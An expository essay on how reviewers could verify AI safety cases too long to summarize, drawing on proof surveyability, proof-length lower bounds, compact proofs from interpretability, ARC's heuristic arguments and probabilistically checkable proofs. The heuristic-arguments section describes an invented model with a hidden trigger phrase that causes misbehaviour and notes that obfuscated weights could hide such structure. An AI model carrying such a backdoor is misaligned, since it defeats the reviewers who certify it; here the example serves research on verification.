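# Verifying safety arguments too long for anyone to summarize

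## Proofs, safety cases and what it means to summarize an argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power write safety cases to justify putting a system into service, and AI developers have begun to do the same for their models. Someone else, often a regulator or an outside reviewer, then has to decide whether the argument holds. This is manageable if the argument is compact, meaning that a competent reader can judge the whole from a short version. Some arguments may have no such version. Mathematicians have encountered arguments too long for one reader since the 1960s and now have machine-checked proofs of tens of millions of lines, so their experience may suggest ways to check arguments that nobody can summarize.

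### The parts of a safety case

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the usual form. A claim is a statement, true or false, about some property of a particular thing. An argument, in the narrow sense that safety engineers give the word, is the reasoning that connects a claim to whatever supports it. Evidence is material that establishes facts a reader can trust, such as test results or simulations. Claims rest on smaller claims and these eventually rest on evidence, so the whole has the shape of a tree. Here is an invented one, about a modest language model that a company wants to sell as an office assistant:

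1. Claim: the model cannot break into a company's network without an expert's help.
2. Argument: every break-in requires turning a software flaw into a working attack, so a model that cannot do that cannot break in.
3. Smaller claim: the model cannot turn software flaws into working attacks.
4. Evidence: in 300 test runs on 60 known flaws, the model produced no working attack.
5. Evidence: an outside team, free to retrain the model and give it tools, got no working attack out of it either.

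Nodes 4 and 5 support node 3, and node 2 connects node 3 to node 1. A reviewer could confirm every detail of both pieces of evidence and still wrongly accept node 1, because node 2 is false. An intruder with a stolen password doesn't need a software flaw. The step from the tests to node 3 is also weak, because 300 failures make a success unlikely but don't rule it out. Much AI assurance rests on this kind of inference, so a safety case can be laid out like a proof without proving its conclusion. As Lee and colleagues point out, an aircraft engineer builds to a precise specification and can argue from the components to the whole, whereas the developers of a large model discover its capabilities after training and often have no settled right answers to test against.

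A careful reader will probably find the bad node in a tree of five, but it is much less clear that they would find it in a tree of fifty thousand. AI researchers call a flawed argument obfuscated when it consists of many plausible parts and nobody involved can locate the flaw. The term comes from work on debate, a procedure in which two AI systems argue for and against a claim before a weaker judge. The natural response to an argument's size is modular review, which means splitting the argument into parts with stated interfaces and giving the parts to different people. In the example, one reviewer could take nodes 3 to 5 and another nodes 1 and 2, with the wording of node 3 as the interface. If one reviewer takes "software flaws" to mean the sixty in the test and the other takes it to mean any flaw, each can approve their part in good faith even though the whole argument fails.

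### Proofs, and software that checks them

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement follows from assumptions its readers already accept. Devlin (2014), in *What is a proof, really?*, recalls that as a college freshman he could have defined a proof exactly, as a finite list of assertions that ends with the statement in question and in which each assertion either is an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier ones by a rule of inference. Such a list is a formal proof if every line is in a fully specified symbolic language. Mathematicians rarely write formal proofs by hand. They publish prose with gaps that a trained reader can fill. After a career of writing and refereeing such prose, Devlin had come to distrust his freshman definition.

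In *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, Hamami (2019) sets out what he calls the standard view, that a prose proof is rigorous exactly when a routine translation would turn it into a formal proof. Hamami describes this view as close to orthodoxy among mathematicians, though philosophers have criticized it heavily.

Formalization means rewriting a statement and its proof in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. People do this in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean. Much of a proof assistant consists of tools that search for steps and fill in routine ones. These tools may have bugs, but whatever they produce is checked by the kernel, the small part of the program that must be correct for its verdicts to deserve trust. According to the Lean language reference, this check protects against accidental bugs in the proof-writing tools and against unfinished proofs. A formal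 proof therefore works as a certificate, a record that lets a simple checker confirm a result without trusting whoever found it. A simpler certificate is the pair 83 and 97, which shows that 8,051 is not prime. The pair takes some effort to find, but anyone can check it in seconds by multiplying.

The kernel's verdict always applies to a formal statement, which is the exact claim with its definitions and is separate from its proof. In an example from Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the documentation of a commercial checking tool, the statement is `theorem add_comm (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a`, which means that the order of addition makes no difference for natural numbers. The proof is `Nat.add_comm a b`, which refers to a fact already in Lean's library. A user can also write the statement with `sorry` in place of the proof, which leaves the claim unproved.

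After a proof passes the check, most of what can still be wrong is in the statement. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a user can define some complicated-looking assertion, name it TheRiemannHypothesis and prove it, although it has nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis. A user can even redefine the natural numbers and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel will correctly accept such proofs. The Lean reference also cautions that users can add axioms, that a false axiom makes every statement provable, and that Lean cannot check whether added axioms are consistent. So a person still has to read the statement, the definitions and the axioms, but the approach is attractive because these are usually far shorter than the proof. It is not obvious that this would remain true for a formal statement that an AI system is "safe enough", since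 there is no agreed definition of that term.

### What "surveyable" means

In 1979 a computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem prompted the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko to ask what an argument needs to be a proof. *The Crucial Role of Proof* (Womack, 1993) sets out Tymoczko's answer that proofs are convincing, surveyable and formalizable. By surveyable he meant that a competent mathematician can check the proof and comprehend all of it, even if that takes months. The four-colour proof convinced people, and most mathematicians thought it could be formalized, but no one could work through the computer's part in a lifetime. Confidence in that part rested on facts about the machine and the program, which Tymoczko considered the kind of evidence an experiment provides. He concluded that anyone who accepted the theorem had changed the meaning of "proof".

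Thomas Tymoczko compared the computer used to prove the four-color theorem with Simon, an imaginary Martian genius who says of the hard steps in his proofs that the details are too long to include but that he has verified them. His colleagues accept this because Simon is such a good mathematician. An AI model that reports having checked a long safety argument is in much the same position.

Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people assure themselves that a proof is correct, not part of what makes it a proof. He saw computers as extending the means of surveying, as pencils and log tables did before them. Womack similarly separates the question of whether something is a proof from whether anyone can recognize it as one. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed with Tymoczko that the proof had an empirical element but denied that this was new, since calculation has always had one. These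 replies seem to refute Tymoczko's claim about the meaning of the word "proof", but not his practical point that when nobody has surveyed an argument, trust in it depends on how reliable the checker was. Dag Prawitz, who agreed that the theorem's grounds were partly empirical, added that a computer's report may deserve more trust than a person's.

Tymoczko also never settled what surveying is. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, show that he used the word variously for taking a proof in at a glance, verifying it step by step, and doing the calculations by hand. Bassler (2006), in *The surveyability of mathematical proof*, suggested a distinction that clears this up. An argument is locally surveyable if a person can follow each step from the one before, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp its structure and see why the steps together suffice. Lamberov (2024),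 in *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof*, classes the four-colour proof as globally but not locally surveyable, since its plan is clear but it has far too many steps. A proof can also be locally but not globally surveyable. A search program might produce a 300-line derivation in which every line follows by a rule that students know, and a reader could verify them all without any idea why the steps lead to the conclusion. Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, hold that to understand a proof is to reconstruct the plan behind it, which this reader has not done.

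### Four properties that are easy to confuse

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion follows from the premises, whether or not anyone can tell |
| Checkable step by step | Each step is explicit enough for a person or a program to confirm it separately |
| Surveyable as a whole | One person can grasp the plan and see why the steps suffice |
| Compact | A short version exists from which a competent reader can judge whether the whole holds |

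An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. In the safety case above, node 1 follows from nodes 2 and 3, but node 2 is false. An argument can also be checkable even if no person could finish checking it. A formal proof of a billion steps can be checked step by step, but at ten seconds a step a reader would need over three hundred years without sleep, so it is not even locally surveyable. Womack observes that surveyability and formalizability often conflict, because spelling out every step makes a proof drastically longer.

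A proof can be long and still be surveyable. The idea of surveyability is older than Tymoczko, and Floyd (2023), in *"Surveyability" in Hilbert, Wittgenstein and Turing*, connects it in all three thinkers with being able to communicate and reproduce a proof. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, also reads Wittgenstein as requiring a form that people can recognize and repeat, even if the proof is long and hard. A specialist may be able to survey a 600-page proof after a year of work, but that doesn't help a referee who has a week. Even specialists have limits, and *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) reports the mathematician Peter Scholze's observation that some proofs no longer fit as a whole into human memory and that referees cannot verify them.

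A small example separates compactness from the rest. The first n odd numbers add up to n²: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on. Suppose someone wants to be sure of this for every n up to 1,000. One way is to keep a running total, adding the next odd number each time and comparing the result with n². The last step adds 1,999 to 998,001 and gives 1,000,000. That makes a thousand additions, and a schoolchild could verify any of them. The other way is induction, which means proving the first case and then proving that each case brings the next one with it:

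- For n = 1, the sum is 1, which is 1².
- If the first n odd numbers sum to n², then adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)².

Both arguments are valid and can be checked step by step. Both are also surveyable as wholes, since the plan of the additions (add, compare, repeat) is simple. But the additions are not compact. Their natural summary is "I added them all up and they matched", which doesn't let a reader judge whether the person added correctly. The reader has to redo the sums or trust whoever did them. The two lines of induction need no summary, and they also prove the pattern for n = 1,001 and beyond, which the additions do not cover. The induction also shows why the pattern holds. Enayat notes that a proof can certify a conclusion without explaining it, as the additions do. The summary of a safety case can easily resemble the summary of the additions. "We ran 40,000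 tests and the model passed" briefly describes an argument, but a reader cannot judge the argument from it.

### Three ways to be too long to summarize

The thousand additions formed a long argument, although their conclusion had a two-line proof. An argument's length is therefore poor evidence of how long the shortest argument for the same conclusion is, and "too long to summarize" can mean three different things.

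The argument may be badly organized, with repetition or detours that a good editor could remove without any new idea. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) measured how much of the available shortening people obtain when they split a proof into intermediate results and reuse them. The figure was 73 percent across 143,439 proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and 61 percent in human research code. AI-written proofs had two to four times as much compression left to gain as Mathlib's. The measure captures only repetition, so any saving from a better idea would be additional. A safety case that restates one set of test results under a dozen headings has the same fault and can be fixed by editing.

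An argument may also be long only when written in the concepts people have now. Someone who can add but has never met algebra or induction can support the claim about odd numbers only by adding. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) uses place notation to model how new concepts help. A number that would need a million strokes takes seven digits, because readers have learned once what each digit's position means. Mathematics similarly builds definitions on other definitions. *Compression is all you need* (2026) measured the effect in Mathlib by expanding statements into their most basic terms. The expanded length roughly doubled with each layer of definitions while the written length stayed about constant, so twenty layers shorten a statement by a factor of about a million. An argument about why an AI model behaves well might also become much shorter if researchers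 had names for what the model's parts do, but Lee and colleagues note that nobody can yet interpret the internal mechanisms of large neural networks in causal terms. The remedy in this case is research to find such concepts, and nobody can promise when it will succeed.

The remaining possibility is that no choice of concepts would make the argument short. *Where the Buffalo Roam* raises the question of true statements that have only enormous proofs, and reports a proposal that short proofs of complicated statements reflect some underlying symmetry. The odd-number example fits this proposal well, because its thousand steps are all the same step and so reduce to one. If a model's good behaviour in a million situations depended on a million unrelated facts about the model, the argument could not be shortened this way. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* adds that speed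 would not help in the worst cases, since even AI agents a billion times faster than people could not handle a proof with a googol steps (a one followed by a hundred zeros).

These situations look alike to a reviewer, who in each case has only a very long argument. Finding a short version proves that one exists, but years of failing to find one are weak evidence that none does, since someone may still discover the missing concept. Showing that an argument is long whatever concepts it uses requires a proof that no shorter one exists.

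## Theory: when an argument has no short version

Logicians and complexity theorists have proved that many statements have only long proofs. Each of these results holds for particular axioms and rules of inference, and adding a single axiom or rule can make a short proof possible.

### Gödel's speed-up theorem

Kurt Gödel was the first to study the lengths of proofs, in a short 1936 paper (Buss 2021, *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*). He compared systems of arithmetic whose statements are about numbers only (first order), about sets of numbers as well (second order), about sets of such sets (third order), and so on. Gödel claimed that for any function f that a computer can calculate, however fast it grows, infinitely many statements are provable in two neighbouring systems but have a shortest proof of some length k in the higher system and of more than f(k) in the lower one. Buss (1994),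 in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof of this. He also showed that the speed-up is unbounded if length means the number of steps, because there is a family of statements that can all be proved within a fixed number of steps in the higher system, while no fixed number is enough in the lower one.

A sentence about its own proofs shows how this can happen. Peano arithmetic is the standard first-order system for whole numbers, and a googolplex is a one followed by a googol zeros. Consider this sentence:

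> Peano arithmetic has no proof of this sentence with fewer than a googolplex symbols.

Suppose the sentence had a proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols. The sentence would then be false, and Peano arithmetic could prove it false by checking the short proof symbol by symbol, so the system would contradict itself. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the sentence is true and all its proofs in that system have at least a googolplex symbols. A proof of that length does exist, because one can list all the shorter strings of symbols and check that none of them proves the sentence. But anyone who adds the axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent" can turn this paragraph into a proof of modest length.

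An argument's length depends on what its readers already accept. If they accept the conclusion as an axiom, the proof takes one line. Similarly, the premise "models trained in this way never pursue hidden goals" would shorten almost any safety argument about such a model, but the reviewer would then have to find out whether the premise is true.

### A chessboard with two corners missing

The permitted kinds of step matter as much as the axioms. Remove two opposite corners from a chessboard, leaving 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover them, if each domino covers two adjacent squares? Two lines show that they cannot:

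- Opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other.
- Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each.

Someone who doesn't think of the colours has to try placements, backing up whenever a square becomes impossible to cover. SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a set of yes/no constraints can all hold at once, do a refined version of this. Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026), in *Apply All, Prove Once*, report that on a 20-by-20 board a leading solver produced a proof with over 65 million clauses. (A clause is a line of the form "this or that or that".)

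A faster solver of the same kind wouldn't help much. *Hardness of Random Reordered Encodings of Parity for Resolution and CDCL* (2024) explains that one can write out a standard solver's run as a proof in resolution, a system whose only rule derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". Michael Alekhnovich proved in 2004 that every resolution proof for the chessboard problem grows exponentially with the size of the board. The constraints describe only where dominoes lie, and resolution has no way to introduce colours or counts.

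Extended resolution adds one rule, which lets a proof name a combination of existing variables and then reason with the name. Bryant and colleagues used it to build counters. Each counter covers the dominoes that cross from one column to the next, adding one for each that starts on a black square and subtracting one for each that starts on a white square. The counters work modulo 3 to keep the numbers small. The total stays the same from column to column, but the missing corner in the last column makes that total impossible there. These proofs stay under a million clauses for boards up to 140 squares wide, or 384 with reusable lemmas. From a width of about 380, the proof is shorter than the list of constraints that states the problem. However, their tools became impractically slow at checking even these short proofs beyond a width of 420, taking more than 30,000 seconds.

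### Pigeons and stronger rules

Armin Haken proved the first exponential lower bound for unrestricted resolution in 1985. His example was the pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons cannot occupy n holes unless two of them share a hole. He showed that every resolution proof of this principle, including any not yet found, has a number of steps exponential in n.

Stephen Cook had already found a short proof in extended resolution in 1976. Suppose ten pigeons sit in nine holes without sharing. Remove the tenth pigeon and the ninth hole. If another pigeon was in the ninth hole, move it to the hole that the tenth pigeon left. Now nine pigeons sit in eight holes without sharing. Repeating this eventually leaves two pigeons in one hole without sharing, which is impossible. The new variables in the proof describe where the pigeons sit after each move, and the total length grows only as about n⁴.

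Bryant and colleagues show how much one such idea can speed up a proof. They used a solver to try to prove that ten colours are too few for a 10-by-10 board if squares a queen's move apart must differ in colour. It had found no proof after an hour. They then supplied the pigeonhole-type lemma that if ten squares in a line all have different colours, each of the ten colours appears among them. The lemma takes about 2,500 steps to prove and applies to 22 rows, columns and diagonals. With its consequences added, the solver finished in 12.5 seconds, and a checker verified the whole proof in 11 seconds.

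A lower bound on proof length can thus depend more on the rules of the proof system than on the theorem. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) gives an extreme example. When the numbers are written in binary, the law (xy)z = x(yz) has only long proofs in resolution and in bounded-depth Frege systems, which allow more complicated formulas on each line than resolution does but limit their nesting. In ordinary arithmetic, the law has a short proof by induction.

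Such results are scarce for stronger rules. Frege systems without the nesting limit are textbook propositional logic, and according to *Exponential Gaps Between Intuitionistic Linear Extended Frege Systems* (2026), proving that any family of statements needs more than polynomial length in them (more than any fixed power of the statement's length) remains a major open problem. *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (2026) describes a bound that Braun proved in 2026 for a weaker system, resolution with added reasoning about odd and even sums. But Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), a status page from December, still lists bounded-depth Frege systems with modular counting as open. Mathematicians and engineers reason with far more than any of these systems allow, so researchers have almost no means of showing that an ordinary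 argument must be long.

### Why "no input causes failure" is hard to certify

If a model fails on some input, that input is a short certificate of the failure, since anyone can check it by running the model. The claim that no input causes failure has no obvious short certificate. Testing every input would verify the claim, but a model that reads 1,000 tokens (pieces of text) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4,699 possible inputs.

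In complexity theory, a yes/no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate of polynomial length that a computer can check in polynomial time. It belongs to coNP if every "no" has such a certificate. For any model that a computer can run quickly, "Does some input cause failure?" is in NP and "Is every input safe?" is in coNP. If every coNP question also had short certificates for "yes", NP would equal coNP, and most complexity theorists expect that it does not.

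In 1979, Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow connected the question of whether NP = coNP to the length of proofs. They defined a proof system as any fast procedure for checking proofs in which every truth of propositional logic, and nothing else, has a proof. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) defines a system as polynomially bounded if, for some constant c, every truth of length m has a proof of length at most m^c. Such a system exists exactly when NP = coNP. So if NP and coNP differ, every proof system leaves some truths without short proofs. This goes further than the resolution results because it covers all possible rules. But the truths without short proofs may differ from system to system, and the theorem doesn't show that any claim about a particular AI model is one of them.

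Nobody has proved that NP and coNP differ. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which means that some questions with quickly checkable answers have no quick method of solution. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. A month earlier, the two companies' models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that a standard constraint puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. Experts' belief that a problem is hard therefore does not establish a lower bound. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's method beats brute force only on puzzles with more than 10^10,000 variables. Lower bounds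 also call for caution, because a theorem about how proofs grow may mean little for problems of the sizes people meet.

Even where a short proof exists, finding it can be infeasible. *Pebble Games, Proof Complexity, and Time-Space Trade-offs* (2013) reports that finding a shortest resolution proof is NP-hard, and so is approximating its length. This means that a fast method for either problem would give fast methods for every problem in NP. Gödel had raised a similar question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, asking how long a machine needs to decide whether a statement has a proof of k symbols. In *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, Buss (1995) proved Gödel's claim that the time must grow at least in proportion to k. That lower bound is far below the exponential time needed to try every string.

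### Compact proofs about trained networks

These theorems concern the hardest cases, not the networks that developers train. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how short a proof about a trained network could be. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights, what algorithm it has learned. They trained 151 very small transformers (the kind of network behind language models) to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks were right 99.92 percent of the time on average. The researchers then tried to prove that a given network's accuracy was at least some figure, using as little computation as possible. Each proof combined a short general argument with a calculation on the network's weights, so they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic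 operations.

Running the network on all 16.8 million inputs gives the exact accuracy and the longest proof. To shorten it, Gross and colleagues used the network's structure. Its attention mechanism takes a weighted average over the four numbers, so a mixture of wrong numbers does no more damage than the worst of them alone, and it is enough to check inputs that contain at most three different numbers. They had also found how the networks solve the task. A number's attention depends almost entirely on its size, rising about 3.4-fold with each step up, and the network then copies whatever it attends to most. They could therefore handle many smaller numbers together by treating them all as the worst one.

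| Proof | Operations (rounded) | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating out what barely varies | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The proofs in the last two rows have the same length, so the difference between their guarantees comes from knowing which quantities inside the network hardly change. Across the paper's 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave less of the network unexplained. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that fitted the simplified description more closely. This evidence comes from one toy task, but it supports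 the idea that an argument about a network can shrink as people learn what the network does.

The main obstacle was noise. The attention pattern results from multiplying several matrices, each of which is a simple matrix plus a small, patternless remainder. These remainders do little harm in the real network, but a proof that doesn't calculate their combined effect has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude above the true error, which made the guarantee worthless. Multiplying out the matrices would fix this, but that is the long calculation the proof was meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues speculate that often no short, human-readable description exists of why such errors fail to build up. If they are right, some true claims about networks are non-compact because they depend on a huge number of small errors that happen to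 cancel.

Later work has improved the method without removing this obstacle. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) recounts that Wu and colleagues (2025) studied networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic, and found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee at the same proof length. In all of this work people had to write a proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* describes a way to generate one from a crosscoder, a tool that learns to describe a network's activity in all its layers with a single set of features. If ε is the error of that description after one layer, the error after the next is at most

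Kε + δ,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and δ is the new error it adds. The trouble is visible in the formula. If K were 2 in each of 30 layers, the bound on the first error would grow a billionfold, whatever happened in practice. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for individual layers of one type but none for the whole model.

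Part of δ arises because several features act on the same neuron at once. The researchers penalized this overlap when training the crosscoder, which raised the largest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 80 percent and increased the crosscoder's error in reproducing the network's activity by only a fifth. Better descriptions may therefore reduce the error terms, but nobody has yet obtained a useful guarantee for the whole model this way.

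### Heuristic arguments

Gross and colleagues suggest assuming that the noise is typical rather than worst-case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, is trying to make such reasoning precise. It calls the result a heuristic argument, which treats unexplained quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation.

An invented example shows how a heuristic argument differs from a proof. Suppose a model accepts only inputs of 25 characters, or 200 bits, and misbehaves only if an input's cryptographic fingerprint equals one fixed 256-bit value. There are 2^200 inputs, and each has a 2^−256 chance of matching if fingerprints behave like random numbers. The chance that any input matches is then about 2^−56, or one in 72 quadrillion. This is a short argument that the model is safe. Nobody knows a short proof, though, and the only evident way to prove it is to try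 every input. Unlike a proof, the heuristic argument can also be wrong. If the programmer picked a trigger phrase and stored its fingerprint, the model will misbehave on that phrase, and the calculation is wrong because it leaves out how the value was chosen.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that any such surprise has an explanation that someone can supply. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* takes the idea from mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For instance, if 11 percent of the digits of π were threes, one would expect to find out why. ARC's formal version concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of 3n bits into a string of the same length and never turn two inputs into the same output. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending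 in n zeros.

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each would have a chance of 1 in 1,024 of ending in ten zeros too, so one would expect about a thousand hits. The chance of no hits at all would be about 1 in 10^445. Some circuits do have property P, such as the circuit that flips every bit, but the reason is then easy to see. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that a fast checker exists which takes a circuit and a piece of written advice, such that:

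- for every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes the checker accept;
- for 99 percent of random circuits, no advice does.

Deciding whether a circuit has property P is coNP-hard, so a checker that was never wrong would imply NP = coNP. ARC avoids this by allowing the checker some mistakes, but these can be serious. Consider circuits that leave the first n bits alone and scramble the rest. By the same kind of estimate, about 37 percent of them have property P. ARC acknowledges that the checker would have to accept these. The fact that the first n bits stay fixed should be enough for it to do so, but this is also true of the other 63 percent, so the checker would probably accept them too, even though they lack the property. In such a case, acceptance means only that the property would be unsurprising, which is much less than a safety case needs.

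Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't guarantee short arguments about large models. "Polynomial length" is short compared with trying every input, but it can be far longer than the circuit itself. ARC suspects that advice not much longer than the circuit would always be enough, but for a network with a trillion weights, even that limit would allow a trillion symbols or more. ARC intends these explanations for software and doesn't expect people to understand them.

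Nobody has settled the conjecture, and ARC thinks that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics probably cannot prove it. Researchers have begun looking for ways to test it. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proved that certain wide networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs, which makes them a natural baseline for detecting coincidences. Under one plausible extra assumption, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* (2025) proves that a slightly weaker version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones. Given that assumption, a counterexample to any of the stronger versions would refute the conjecture.

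*Competing with sampling* describes the more concrete goal that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has mostly pursued since 2025, which is to outperform random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that ARC's methods must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. One of its examples is the share of numbers below 2^30 that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone tests 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 52 percent. ARC's kind of estimator starts at 50 percent, because nothing favours even over odd, and corrects only for the 1,000 numbers tested, which gives about 50.000002 percent. In a safety case, this rule forbids concluding from 300 tests that found no attack that the model cannot attack.

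The results so far cover networks without learned structure. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network with random weights more efficiently than sampling does. For networks that have learned something, *A Mike's-Eye View* concedes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example, and calls continued failure to find one "a huge red flag". It also raises a problem like the stored fingerprint. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were like that, a short explanation could exist but be impossible to recover from them. ARC's answer is to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms, much as someone who saw the programmer choose the trigger phrase would know it.

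### What would show that a safety argument must be long

To prove that a safety argument has no short version, someone would need a lower bound on proof length with several features that existing bounds lack. The bound would have to apply to the formal safety statement about the actual model, and cover every proof in a system with all the axioms and kinds of step that reviewers accept, including new definitions. It would also have to give a specific minimum number of steps, too many for anyone to read, for a model of that size. Even such a bound would rule out only short proofs, so a short heuristic argument might still be good enough for the decision.

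The most tempting evidence is the size of a known proof. The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, but that doesn't show that the theorem needs them. Other findings also fall short:

| Finding | Why it would not be enough |
|---|---|
| A lower bound in resolution or another weak system | Richer rules may allow a short proof, as they do for the chessboard |
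| A proof that NP ≠ coNP | Some claims would lack short proofs in each system, but perhaps not the claim about this model |
| Short proofs about a model give only worthless guarantees | Someone may come to understand the model better |
| A refutation of the no-coincidence conjecture | Some circuits would lack short explanations, but trained networks might not resemble them |

Alignment research does have a proved lower bound of another kind. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi considers agents, including people, who must reach approximate agreement on many objectives. He proves that with enough agents or objectives, no amount of computing power removes the need for extensive communication. The theorem sets a minimum on the communication needed to agree on what they want, but it does not bound the length of an argument that a finished model is safe.

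A true lower bound would also apply to only one model and one claim, and a developer can change both. In the fingerprint example, deleting the line that compares fingerprints removes the need for any argument about it. In the experiment by Gross and colleagues, proving a guarantee of 95.3 percent instead of the exact accuracy made the proof four million times shorter. If a safety argument is inherently long, the developer could look for a different model or a weaker claim that would still be adequate before turning to methods that check a long argument without reading all of it.

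## Theory: checking a long argument while reading little of it

If a developer cannot find a model or a claim that can be supported by a shorter argument, someone has to check the long one. Theoretical computer scientists know three ways for a checker with little time to verify the work of a more powerful party it does not trust. These are certificates, which need an exact checking rule; probabilistically checkable proofs, which need a complete formal proof; and debate, which needs an opponent who can find flaws.

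### Certificates

Multiplying 83 by 97 proves that 8,051 is not prime, even if a buggy program or a dishonest rival found those factors. The review article *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* (2009) similarly treats every system of logic as a fast program that accepts or rejects the evidence offered for an assertion.

A certificate can also settle a question while revealing very little. Dividing 2^8,050 by 8,051 leaves a remainder of 2,274. If 8,051 were prime, the remainder would be 1, by Fermat's little theorem, so 8,051 is not prime. Computers do this calculation quickly even for numbers with hundreds of digits, but it shows only that a number has factors and gives no hint of what they are.

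Certificates work well for long arguments because a computer does the reading and a person needs to understand only the claim. But they require a mechanical rule for telling good evidence from bad, and nobody has one for claims such as "these 300 tests resemble what real intruders would try", which safety cases usually contain.

### Probabilistically checkable proofs

The program that checks a certificate still reads all of it. With a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, the checker can read only a few randomly chosen bits.

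An ordinary proof can't be checked by reading only a little of it, because one hidden error is enough to "prove" anything, as in trick proofs that 1 = 2. If one step in a million is bad, a reader who checks a random step has a one in a million chance of finding it. *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* describes a partial improvement. A computer can translate "this assertion has a proof of at most N symbols" into a long list of constraints, each on three yes/no variables. A proof then becomes a choice of yes or no for every variable. If the assertion has no such proof, every choice breaks at least one constraint, and a critic can show that a given choice fails by pointing to the three variables in a broken constraint. But some choices break only one constraint, so a random check is still nearly useless.

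The PCP theorem guarantees a much better format. Arora and Safra, in *Probabilistic Checking of Proofs*, reduced the number of bits a checker must read to less than the logarithm of the problem's size, and a companion paper by Arora and four others made it constant. A correct proof in the new format passes every check. If the assertion is false, a random check fails with at least some fixed probability, whatever the author writes and however long the proof is. *State of the Art Report* (2023) puts the chance of missing a false assertion at one half per check, so twenty independent checks would all miss it less than once in a million. Håstad showed in 1997 that three bits per check are enough.

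The format works by spreading errors out. Take a "proof" that consists of two numbers, 3 and 5. Draw the straight line that has height 3 at position 1 and height 5 at position 2, and write down its height at every position from 0 to 100. Changing the 5 to a 6 tilts the line, which changes its height everywhere except at position 1. Comparing the two lists at one random position therefore reveals the change 100 times out of 101. Longer proofs need polynomials with more variables and higher powers, but two different polynomials of low degree also disagree at almost every position.

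Moshkovitz, in *The Tale of the PCP Theorem*, outlines how a verifier can check a proof without a correct copy to compare it with. The verifier must confirm that a certain sum, with one term for each position in the proof, equals zero. If the proof has a million positions, each can have a six-digit label. The grand total is then the sum of ten subtotals, one for each first digit, each subtotal is the sum of ten smaller ones, and so on. An author who lies about the grand total must also misstate a subtotal, but only one of the ten, and then only one of the ten below that, down to a single term. A verifier who picks each digit at random would reach that false term once in a million tries.

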